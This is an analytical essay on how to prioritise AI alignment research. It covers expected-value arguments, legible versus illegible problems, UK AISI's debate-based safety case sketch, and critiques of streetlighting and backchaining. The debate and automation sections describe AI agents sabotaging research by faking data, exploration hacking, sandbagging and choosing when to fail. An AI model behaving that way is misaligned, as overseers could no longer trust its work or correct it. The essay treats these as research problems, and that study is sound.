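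Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored research areas by how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe. He gave one out of ten to both robustness research, which tries to make AI systems reliable in conditions unlike their training, and preference learning, which teaches systems what people want. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to pay for this work, and he expects them to use it mainly to release products sooner. He rated both areas higher for what researchers learn by working in them.

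This reasoning assumes a simple model in which a company releases a system once it is reliable enough. Better robustness research gets the system to that standard earlier but does not make it more reliable at release.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that companies look at several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed scores add up to ten, and would have released one that scored five on each. If research adds two points of reliability, the release comes earlier, but the system is safer, scoring seven on reliability and three on speed.

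Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he treats it as the only factor. He added that he wasn't telling people to fear robustness research for shortening the time until powerful AI, only that he didn't think it did much direct good. Neither of them cited records of release decisions in this exchange, although a history of what companies gave up to release earlier would be the obvious evidence.

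Christiano and Critch also weight possible futures differently. Christiano worries a great deal about AI systems that try to do things nobody wants. Critch thinks catastrophe is more likely to come from other problems, such as many AI systems and institutions interacting badly while each system serves its own user. He therefore prefers research that helps governments make demands on companies. A company will find it harder to claim that a demand is impossible if the technique needed to meet it is one year away rather than ten.

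A commenter who had worked for a medical equipment maker doubted that governments need to wait for such research. Medical device regulators already require a full record of how a company developed and tested its product, and can keep the product off the market. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new technique.

*Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes very useful before it becomes trustworthy. A company might then make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and most of that risk would fall on other people. On this account, improving alignment could raise the risk at one stage and lower it later.

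Wei Dai (2025) gives a more general argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow a release while it remains unsolved. One example is a model that helps people build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow or commonly overlooked, so leaders may allow a release without noticing it.

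Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay the release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on very legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and perhaps increases it. He would prefer people to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Once a problem becomes legible, he thinks they should move on, because further work on it could do harm.

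In the invented example, suppose that A solves a legible problem and that the earlier release raises the risk in the hard future by 0.2 percentage points. A's value then falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.020, from 0.040 to 0.020, so even this fairly small side effect makes B the better choice.

The argument depends on leaders refusing to release a system with a known, unsolved problem. A commenter doubted that they would refuse. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Wei Dai replied to a similar objection that readers could replace "legible" with "likely to hold back a release", and the conclusion would still follow. The argument is still valid with that change, but it may apply to few cases. If leaders would release a system despite a known fault, fixing the fault doesn't make the release happen sooner,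 and the ordinary reasons for fixing it still hold.

Other replies accepted much of the reasoning but drew different conclusions. One commenter saw the same logic in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control. As the commenter understood it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies aren't working on yet but will want solved when they are about to release very powerful systems. Someone who thinks company leaders still don't understand most practical safety problems would keep working on those. Wei Dai thinks they already understand many of them, so he looks for problems beyond those.

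Work on legible problems may also be a necessary first step. Christiano has defended work on training models with human ratings of their answers, arguing that it builds knowledge people will need for harder alignment problems. Another commenter thought the same training method makes hidden problems worse. Both could be right, and then the value of such a project depends on whether anyone goes on to work on the harder problems.

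Even the order in which two problems are solved can matter. One newcomer to the field divided alignment into steering an AI and deciding where to steer it. If people learned how to steer first, somebody careless could use the method before anyone had found a good goal, so the newcomer chose to work on goals and keep any ideas about steering private.

### When AI systems can do the research

Wei Dai worked out his argument after wondering why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Carlsmith considers another way a project could lose value, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* If AI systems can soon do alignment research as well as the best human experts, but much faster, then without the human project an AI may produce the same result a little later.

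In the invented example, suppose nobody needs B's result for several years, and there is an 80 percent chance that AI systems will have produced an equally good one by then. B's value falls from 0.026 to about 0.005. But AI systems are less likely to be trustworthy researchers in the hard future, where B does most of its good. If the chance that they produce an equally good result is 80 percent in the middle future and only 30 percent in the hard one, B's value is about 0.015. A researcher who applied the 80 percent discount to every future would therefore undervalue B by a factor of three.

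Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to build an aligned superintelligence, and now thinks this was the wrong question. People could first aim to build AI systems that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research as well as top experts. Building these systems can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and they would help a great deal with the rest. A human project is then valuable if it helps people reach that stage safely, or if it does work that AI systems still couldn't do afterwards.

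How easily people can check the work matters a lot. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He is less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so they might not recognise good work from an AI.

People shouldn't leave all experiments to AI, because they need some of the results before they can trust AI researchers at all. For example, a model may learn to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, as a clever student might learn to write wrong answers that a less clever teacher marks as correct. Anthropic suggests studying this by deliberately adding systematic errors to a reliable way of scoring answers. Researchers make sure the model understands the errors, train it on the faulty scores, and use the reliable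 scores to measure how good its answers are. They can also test whether a proposed method of supervision improves the result. If people wait for AI systems to do this work, they will have to judge the findings without the methods it was meant to provide.

Automation could also fail for reasons largely unrelated to checking. Capable AI systems might sabotage the research or hold back their best work to gain power. There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or companies may not put enough time, money and computing power into the effort. Carlsmith regards these practical failures as extremely serious. A researcher who expects any of them should discount human projects less.

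*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai's list of obscure problems he has tried to explain, includes AI concentrating power and the likely advantage of attackers over defenders. He feels some hopelessness about making them all legible, but suggests that future AI advisers might understand them. One commenter goes further and would leave many philosophical problems to aligned superintelligent AI, arguing that they matter only once AI is extremely capable.

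But many of these problems are philosophical, and philosophy is hard to check in the way that worries Carlsmith. People who give such a problem to an AI may be unable to tell a good answer from one that is merely persuasive. A researcher might therefore do better to work on how to judge an AI's philosophical arguments than to try to answer one of the questions.

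## Deriving research problems from a safety argument

Expected value helps to compare projects that people have already proposed. A research institute with grants to give out also has to find dozens of projects at once, many of them for specialists who have never worked on AI. In May 2025, the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a method for finding them. The team works backward from an argument that an AI system is safe and looks for the parts that have no support.

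### Safety cases and their holes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For a nuclear reactor, engineers might argue that the core stays cool when a pump fails because a second pump starts automatically, and cite tests of the second pump as evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted it for cars, military aircraft and high-rise buildings.

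Nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI systems much more capable than today's. A sketch is a rough early version in which people guess at some of the evidence and leave holes where they have none. *Safety cases at AISI* (UK AISI, 2024) recommends going into detail, even if that takes a lot of guessing, because a detailed argument is easier to inspect for holes. However, a sketch full of guessed details applies to fewer systems.

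The alignment team treats the holes as research problems. Its procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Take a proposal for aligning AI, such as a method of training.
2. Write down the main claim that a developer would have to defend about a system built this way, in a particular use.
3. Split it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keep splitting until each one rests on a proof, an experiment or some other evidence.
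4. Find the claims that have no evidence, and restate each as a question that a specialist could answer without knowing the rest of the argument.
5. Look for people with the right expertise and fund several attempts at each question in parallel.

Deriving research problems from a safety argument is more demanding than writing out the steps for one project, which needs only one believable route to lower risk. The smaller claims in a safety argument must be true and must together be enough to show that the system is safe. Whoever writes the argument must therefore look for ways the system could still be dangerous even if every claim held.

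The team does this because the parts of alignment depend on each other in ways that are hard to spot. For example, a theoretical method is no use until somebody finds an affordable way to run it. The team thinks that without a map of these connections, people drift toward problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect others that matter more to the whole, but it gives no figures for this.

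A map also lets people work in parallel on parts that would otherwise have to be done in sequence. One of the team's problems is to find the situations in which a model that seems well behaved would behave badly. This gives interpretability researchers a narrower target than explaining everything inside the model, while researchers designing training methods can assume that somebody else will solve the problem. The team believes the existing problems are enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

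### A worked example: training by debate

Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, but this stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Proponents hope that an honest debater will usually beat a dishonest one, so the systems learn to be honest.

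A complete argument about a hard question has too many branches for anyone to read, so the debaters focus on one disputed point, then on a disputed point within that, until the judge has only a small question to settle. A good debater chooses each move by anticipating how the rest of the debate would go. This makes one debate evidence about the whole argument, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which moves were best.

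Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses such a system for its own research. The AI agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data. To argue that it won't, the company has to defend four claims.

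| Claim | Some of what is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Evidence that the system isn't avoiding good strategies on purpose |
| A system that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes | A game that liars can't win with confusing arguments, and judges without consistent biases |
| The share of mistakes stays small while the company uses the system | Evidence that continued training keeps up with new situations |
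| So few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The last claim rests on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 0.2 percent are bad, or at most two per run on average. If convincing sabotage takes twenty bad actions, the agent seems to fall well short, even if it places each one where it does the most damage.

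But an average doesn't show when the mistakes happen. An agent that took no bad actions in forty-nine runs and 100 in the fiftieth would also average two per run. UK AISI raises the same concern more generally, pointing out that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose them. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining to keep the error rate down, and on the resets to stop separate runs from coordinating.

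### From a claim to an open problem

The claim that good play means correct answers is hard to check, because people who could check the answers directly wouldn't need debate. Buhl and colleagues get around this by imagining a procedure, far too laborious to run, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. They then need debate to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers to be mostly correct.

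Obfuscated arguments threaten the first of these. A dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find in a reasonable amount of time. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. In earlier versions of debate, the dishonest debater could force a draw this way.

In the worst case, the liar's work grows polynomially with the length of the argument, while the honest debater's grows exponentially. For example, an argument of length 50 might take 50², or 2,500, steps to build and 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, steps to refute. The open problem is then to design a game in which a debater who obfuscates loses and neither side needs an unrealistic amount of computing. A complexity theorist can work on this problem without thinking about data centres or sabotage.

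One candidate is prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other gives each of them a probability. The second can express doubt without naming the faulty step. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that this would work, although the proof was still unpublished.

The candidate also creates a new hole, because it works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues call this assumption stability. They aren't sure how to support it and leave its evidence box blank. When an argument isn't stable, the method gives no answer, so it stays safe but may not be useful. UK AISI therefore asks theorists whether they can turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as they have for some other kinds of computation. It also asks experimenters to change debaters' outputs slightly and see whether the problem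 arises in practice.

The other requirement, that the expensive procedure is mostly right, depends on the judges. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. If judges always trusted arguments with precise figures, the systems would learn to add precise figures.

This gap in the argument leads to work in two fields. Cognitive scientists could test how well people judge small questions in mathematics, where the right answer is known, although the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Theorists could assume that judges are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, and look for a form of debate that reports uncertainty when errors at that rate could reverse the answer.

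The largest gap is probably in the claim that the system has learned to play well. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might avoid ever using a good counterargument in order to hide it from people. One possible test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas like this, but they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee.

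### What the Alignment Project has funded

UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with money from governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers eleven areas, including cryptography, complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

UK AISI's alignment research fund received more than 800 applications, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund shortlisted 101 and announced grants to 60 in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

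The three projects in the announcement show how far the fund has moved beyond the debate sketch. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could help people predict what training will produce. This work is close to the sketch's questions about training. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what the systems should remember or forget, which doesn't obviously fit any of the four claims. The nonprofit LawZero is building Scientist AI, a different proposal for safe AI that has its own gaps.

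Applicants brought their own ideas, and those on the shortlist then worked with UK AISI to sharpen their theory of change. Some of the reasoning about impact therefore came after the choice of project. It could still have counted against a project, because expert reviewers went on to assess the full proposals, and 41 of the 101 received no grant.

The announcement describes plans, since the grants were new, and the hardest questions in the sketch were still open that summer. In June 2026, UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team, including Jacob Pfau, joined other researchers to found Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. They wrote that proofs of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which underlie today's leading models, and that debate is useless if practical training can't reach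 the outcomes where it is safe. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

Funding has been less steady than a plan for parallel work would suggest. UK AISI first announced that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. It later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

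### Where the map could mislead

The list of problems depends on which proposal the safety argument is about. A commenter on the team's agenda didn't expect debate to work, and pointed out that one could instead ask what would make learning from human feedback work, or planning with a learned model of the world. The commenter was glad that some problems on the list would be useful either way, but thought it lacked a category on how an AI could safely acquire concepts too complicated for people to define in advance.

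The team agreed that some of the results should be useful even if debate is not the supervision method used. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, hopes that the same problems would matter if another method replaced debate. This seems likely for exploration hacking and human error, because most methods that train a model on human judgement would face both. It seems much less likely for theorems about prover-estimator debate. A good test would be for people who favour another proposal to write their own sketch and compare the two lists of research problems.

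Resolution's founders still look for gaps in safety arguments, but they no longer start from a single argument or rely on one proposal. They know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, so they plan to pursue several and use partial success in one area to fill gaps in another.

A list can also leave out problems that nobody thought of when splitting the claims. Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on exploration hacking being the main reason that training might settle on the wrong behaviour. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box blank. They also set aside the possibility that a model manipulates its own training more directly, because they assume the system is only slightly better than people. If either judgement is wrong, the system could still be unsafe even if specialists solved every problem on the list.

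Even with a complete solution, the sketch would apply only where a few mistakes do little harm. Buhl and colleagues doubt this will be true of the most dangerous systems. They see the approach partly as a way to get trustworthy help with alignment research before such systems arrive.

Writing the sketch changed at least one person's priorities. In the reply to the commenter, a member of the team wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the problem than before. This is modest evidence that the method does more than justify what people already wanted to study.

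Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, make the more basic criticism that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start by identifying hazards, reduce the risks throughout design and use, and build the safety argument as they go. AI researchers have mostly tried to justify releasing a system that already exists. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

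This criticism is about using safety cases to assure a system, and it has less force against using a sketch to find research problems. A company seeking approval for a release has a reason to hide holes in its argument, whereas a research team looking for projects wants to find them. The debate sketch also focuses more on how developers train the system than most earlier sketches did.

But the criticism does affect which problems end up on the list. Buhl and colleagues start with a system a company wants to use and ask what would show that it is safe. A team that started with the hazards, before anyone had designed the system, might ask what to leave out of the training data, or whether to build a model whose written reasoning people can't follow.

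## The argument that easy problems crowd out important ones

UK AISI's alignment team worries that people drift toward tractable problems and neglect more important ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that this has already happened, and that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists work on what is easy rather than on plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He compares them to the drunk man in the joke that gave the streetlight effect its name, who looks for his keys under a streetlight because "this is where the light is", although he lost them in the park.

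### Who stays in the field

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves. Bob spends the same months on debate. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is finishing things, but it is very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

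Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 30 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one have results to show, and the rest leave. After three years, about 3 people are still working on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one.

The calculation doesn't include the importance of the two problems. Wentworth accepts this and notes that under his model the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. So the model explains how a field could fill up with unimportant work, but a field being full of easy work isn't evidence that the work is unimportant.

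Wentworth applies the same reasoning to AI companies. In his example, a chief executive wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as people, but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that, on a generous reading, might permit it. The executive adopts the more convenient view, and an even more convenient version spreads through the company. Wentworth calls the three Sam, Eliezer and Paul, names most readers in the field will recognize. One reviewer who disliked most of the post agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

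### Turning away from a blank wall

Selection doesn't explain why so many newcomers seem to choose easy problems in the first place. Wentworth's third character, Carol, also starts on ELK. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the problems they need to fix. She wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier within seconds.

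Any reasons she gives for her choice come afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that solving an easier version is still useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

This account is hard to test. Carlsmith has argued at length for getting AI systems to help with alignment, and someone could hold that view after careful thought or use it as an excuse. Wentworth adds that a person argued out of one excuse will find another, so almost any defence of easy work fits his account. His main evidence is a second-hand report of a workshop on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where participants apparently kept making an assumption and then declaring the level impossible without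 it. One commenter doubted that alignment researchers avoid difficulties in this way, since the field rewards people for pointing out new ones.

Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities. He thinks people need roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist to see how to approach the hard problems, and would like such people to form a largely separate community. He points to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a start. One of its organisers felt ambivalent about the praise and defended research on debate as vitally important.

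The argument doesn't mean that a researcher should simply pick the hardest problem available. Wentworth thinks Alice was right about her lack of progress, and he proposes finding people who do have something to try.

### What the hard problem is supposed to be

The argument assumes that the easy problems are mostly the wrong ones. Wentworth says he takes this as given and isn't trying to convince anyone who disagrees. He refers those who do to a series of his own posts and to one by Nate Soares of MIRI.

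In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) expects what he calls a sharp left turn, when an AI system's abilities begin to carry over to many tasks far from its training but its alignment carries over much less well. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. He asks whether each research plan, if it succeeded, would help keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through such a change.

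One plan is to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Truth is far harder to define than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. The plan therefore depends on already having solved the problem it was meant to help with.

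A common plan for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train a second system that reports what the main AI knows. Soares thinks much of the AI's new ability may come from outside training, as human technology built up in culture rather than in genes, so correcting the training might not be enough. The AI's concepts may also become unreadable. Someone who scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution might learn to decode what the animals saw, but still be unable to decode a human's thoughts about topology. If the reporting system kept up, people would need a way to keep it honest too.

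Soares is more positive about interpretability, although he thinks its researchers aim too low. He also praises Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, for attacking the real problem, but he doesn't expect it to succeed. Wentworth is therefore relying partly on a critic who considers him an exception.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that almost nobody is focusing on the technical challenges he finds most central. He doesn't consider the problem extraordinarily hard, but he predicts "death by problem not assailed". He says he would be more hopeful if people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans, even if he doubted every one. As an illustration, if each plan had an independent 2 percent chance of working, five plans would give about a 10 percent chance that at least one worked, and a hundred would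 give about 87 percent.

Wentworth's argument needs stronger support than Soares's post provides. Most of its dialogues are with imaginary versions of real researchers, whom Soares says he has probably misunderstood in important ways. He also says that the post summarises his view without giving the full argument for it. Readers who don't expect a sharp left turn have little reason to accept his verdict on most of the plans.

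Evidence from current models may not settle the matter either, because Soares doesn't expect much more warning before the change. Some people have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is less optimistic, finding that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Soares could consistently accept all of this and reply that it comes from before the change, but people may be unable to test his view until it is too late to act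 on the result.

### Whether small advances add up

Many people who work on easier problems don't think they are avoiding anything. One reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritising tractable problems. Another researcher thinks AI control, interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning could each prevent a catastrophe, although perhaps nobody would know in advance that they would work.

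An easy project can have the same expected value as a hard one aimed at the central problem. Suppose the easy project has a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and the hard one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering it by 5 points. Each lowers the risk by 0.005 points in expectation.

But Wentworth thinks the easy project's effect is close to zero. In the comments, he said four areas, including debate and similar supervision methods, are basically no help in aligning AI much smarter than people, even indirectly. His test is whether the work is general enough to stay relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and changed many other things along the way. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much of today's work will carry over to later systems.

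Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered this argument with the history of AI. For years, many specialists in language and vision thought neural networks were shallow pattern-matchers that learned syntax without meaning. They thought larger networks were only getting better at appearing intelligent. The networks did struggle with basic reasoning, but the work turned out to be real progress. Gao also guesses that at least 90 percent of papers at a leading machine-learning conference have been useless for building AGI, yet the field still moved alarmingly fast.

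Wentworth replied that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much work is bad. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI capabilities research, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale.

This history is a good reason not to dismiss work because it looks shallow. It is less useful for deciding which shallow-looking work to do, since plenty of that work really was shallow. AI developers could also see whether a larger network performed better, whereas an alignment method may appear to work until it fails on a much more capable system.

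The exchange did narrow the disagreement. Wentworth said that with about ten times as long as the field seems to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since given lower priority to one of its main techniques.)

### Hard problems without feedback

Someone working on the hard problems also needs to know whether they are making progress. One commenter thought physicists do well partly because they can test a theory against experiments, and gave string theory as an example where they can't. Its mathematics is beautiful, but physicists still argue about whether it is worth funding.

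The commenter suspected that much alignment theory has the same weakness. For every simple model that captures a complicated system, there may be many similar-looking ones that leave out something essential, and theorists can't tell which is which from a proof. On this view, theorists too could be choosing problems because they are easy to work on, by studying whatever they can prove things about. Another commenter replied that researchers usually have only a handful of plausible models to choose between, but agreed that people struggle without concrete feedback.

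Soares expected that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, the theoretical research he favours would take about a century to explain minds well enough to align them, unless early breakthroughs led to others or many more people joined the work. Someone who expects powerful AI much sooner could therefore accept his account of the problem and still work on something else.

### How many people work on what

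Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough numbers for the distribution of work. The reviewers estimated how many full-time researchers work on many of the agendas and described how the work is supposed to help. These are some of the entries:

| Kind of work | Full-time researchers | How it is supposed to help |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behaviour through training | More than 500 | Current methods keep working as models become more capable |
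| Safeguards, such as filters and monitors | 100 or more | They prevent harm even if the model inside them is unsafe |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 | It reveals bad intentions before the model acts |
| Unlearning | 10–50 | Developers erase dangerous knowledge without retraining the model |
| AI control | 5–50 | People get useful work even from models that try to subvert them |
| Model psychopathology, the study of strange behaviour | 5–20 | Odd failures help explain how models generalise |

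The numbers fit Wentworth's description in one respect. By far the largest group in the table works on iterative alignment. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that progress is generally smooth, that deception is hard for a model without practice, and that models learn roughly human concepts. Soares rejects at least some of these.

But the numbers don't show that he is right or that easy work crowds out anything. Crowding out depends on what people would otherwise have done, and most of the 500 work on training teams at AI companies, which need usable products and would probably employ them anyway. Even Alice didn't leave her hard problem for an easy technical one. The table also includes work that starts from pessimistic assumptions, such as research on AI control.

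The estimates are rough, and some ranges span a factor of ten. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They tried to include early and obscure research but admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". A theorist who has spent two years on a hard problem without publishing could easily be missing.

A better test of the selection model would follow a few hundred newcomers for several years, recording which problems they started on, what they produced, and when their funding stopped. This could show whether people on harder problems leave sooner, though not which problems matter.

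### When the easy problem makes AI more capable

Bob's work on debate may do no good, but it does no obvious harm. Soares mentions something worse, capabilities research that is only superficially about alignment. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks alignment researchers did this on a large scale, and makes the case in *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on the field.

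One of Ngo's main examples is training models on human ratings, which OpenAI researchers first tried on simple behaviours in toy environments and then applied to language models. In one comparison, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. Another project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. The project's leader argued that models able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined. ChatGPT, which someone on the team later described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", drew many billions of dollars into AI.

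The argument is that a safety problem can attract effort because its solution also makes a better product. Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, citing a comparison with a much larger model.

Ngo also criticises a common defence of speeding AI up, which is that if people hold back now, easy improvements will accumulate and arrive all at once later, which would be more dangerous. He objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify advancing research methods, investment and public understanding, and that if all of these come early, little is left to slow progress later. He isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he claims more firmly that people who tend to produce the opposite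 of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the retrospective, quotes the retrospective's list of mistakes that the field may be repeating. One is doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building automated alignment researchers, on which Carlsmith places much of his hope.

Commenters disputed both the history and the lesson. One suggested a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment and drawing attention to AGI will always lead some people to race toward it. If so, the field may not have had a better option. Wei Dai objected that MIRI, whose approach Ngo prefers, had itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo replied that this plan at least failed gracefully because its first step was to develop a theory.

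Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He is right that a subject can look messy only because nobody understands it yet, but both his examples are subjects where someone found a simple theory. Another commenter, who had contributed a main result to a paper Ngo admires, saw little connection between agent foundations and current AI systems. They called agent foundations extremely fun and said they just love doing it.

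## The argument that working backward narrows research too early

The commenter who loves agent foundations gives no account of how the work will lower the risk. Backchaining is meant to discourage people from choosing projects this way. But some alignment researchers think it does harm of its own, by narrowing research too early. The objection usually runs together four claims:

- Constantly asking whether an idea is useful kills it before anyone has developed it.
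- People who want a direct line from their work to lower risk lean on weak premises to get one.
- Nobody can foresee the uses of a major discovery.
- Researchers who share one account of how their work helps also share its mistakes.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Testing ideas too soon

In a 2023 dialogue, the alignment researcher tsvibt asks newcomers not to throw their minds away. One speaker, a newcomer, has seen a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement, which might be a mating dance or a way of scaring off predators by looking like a large group. The newcomer loves animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to learn machine learning, which seems more useful. The other speaker doesn't object to learning machine learning but worries that the newcomer has given up thinking about the octopus.

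tsvibt separates playful thinking, which people do because something has caught their attention, from urgent thinking, which they do because they see how it should help. Forward-chaining counts as urgent here, just like backchaining, because both aim at a result. Interest, in tsvibt's view, picks up on things worth thinking about that people can't yet put into words, and they lose this information if every thought needs a justification. They may also lose the habit, much as a toddler might give up building if somebody knocked over every tower of three blocks.

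One commenter on the dialogue explained how this happens. People who care mainly about impact learn to ask, a few seconds into an idea, whether it would make a difference. The answer is nearly always "probably not", so they never explore nearby ideas. But even very useful ideas start out unpromising and need a lot of work.

adamShimi disliked the dialogue when he first read it, then came back later and recognised his own problem. He calls it "instrumentalization". He cares so much about a goal that each new idea has to pass a test of whether it serves the goal. Most ideas fail, and he trims and twists the others until they sound helpful, after which they feel like obligations.

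Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, five of which are valuable. If the researcher judges each idea immediately, they keep one of the five, but if they first spend three days working on each, they keep four. The later test saves three more valuable ideas but takes 300 working days, or 100 days for each idea saved. That time is well spent if a valuable idea is worth several years of ordinary work, but not if it is worth a month. So the argument is a good reason to delay the test for some ideas, but it doesn't establish how many or for how long. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period before they have to show that doing so was productive.

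tsvibt would probably reject this way of counting. Most people are far from working as hard as they could, so playful thinking may add to their total effort instead of taking time away from alignment. tsvibt also warns against playing because it is useful, since that is a different frame of mind from having fun.

The evidence is almost all personal testimony, and people who recognise themselves in a post are more likely to comment on it. One alignment researcher wrote that six months of following whatever was fun, after learning of the language model GPT-3, produced much of what makes them useful, and that two years of mostly "duty" had since reduced their productivity. Another said they had their best ideas when they felt least guilty about impact. However, one reader replied that they were curious about useful topics and not about useless ones, and such a person would lose little by testing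 ideas early. Another reader found it "awfully convenient" that the fun in the dialogue was mostly physics and mathematics, when most people prefer sport, drawing or dancing. tsvibt answered that the dialogue was about playful thinking, which is narrower than fun.

### Leaning on weak premises

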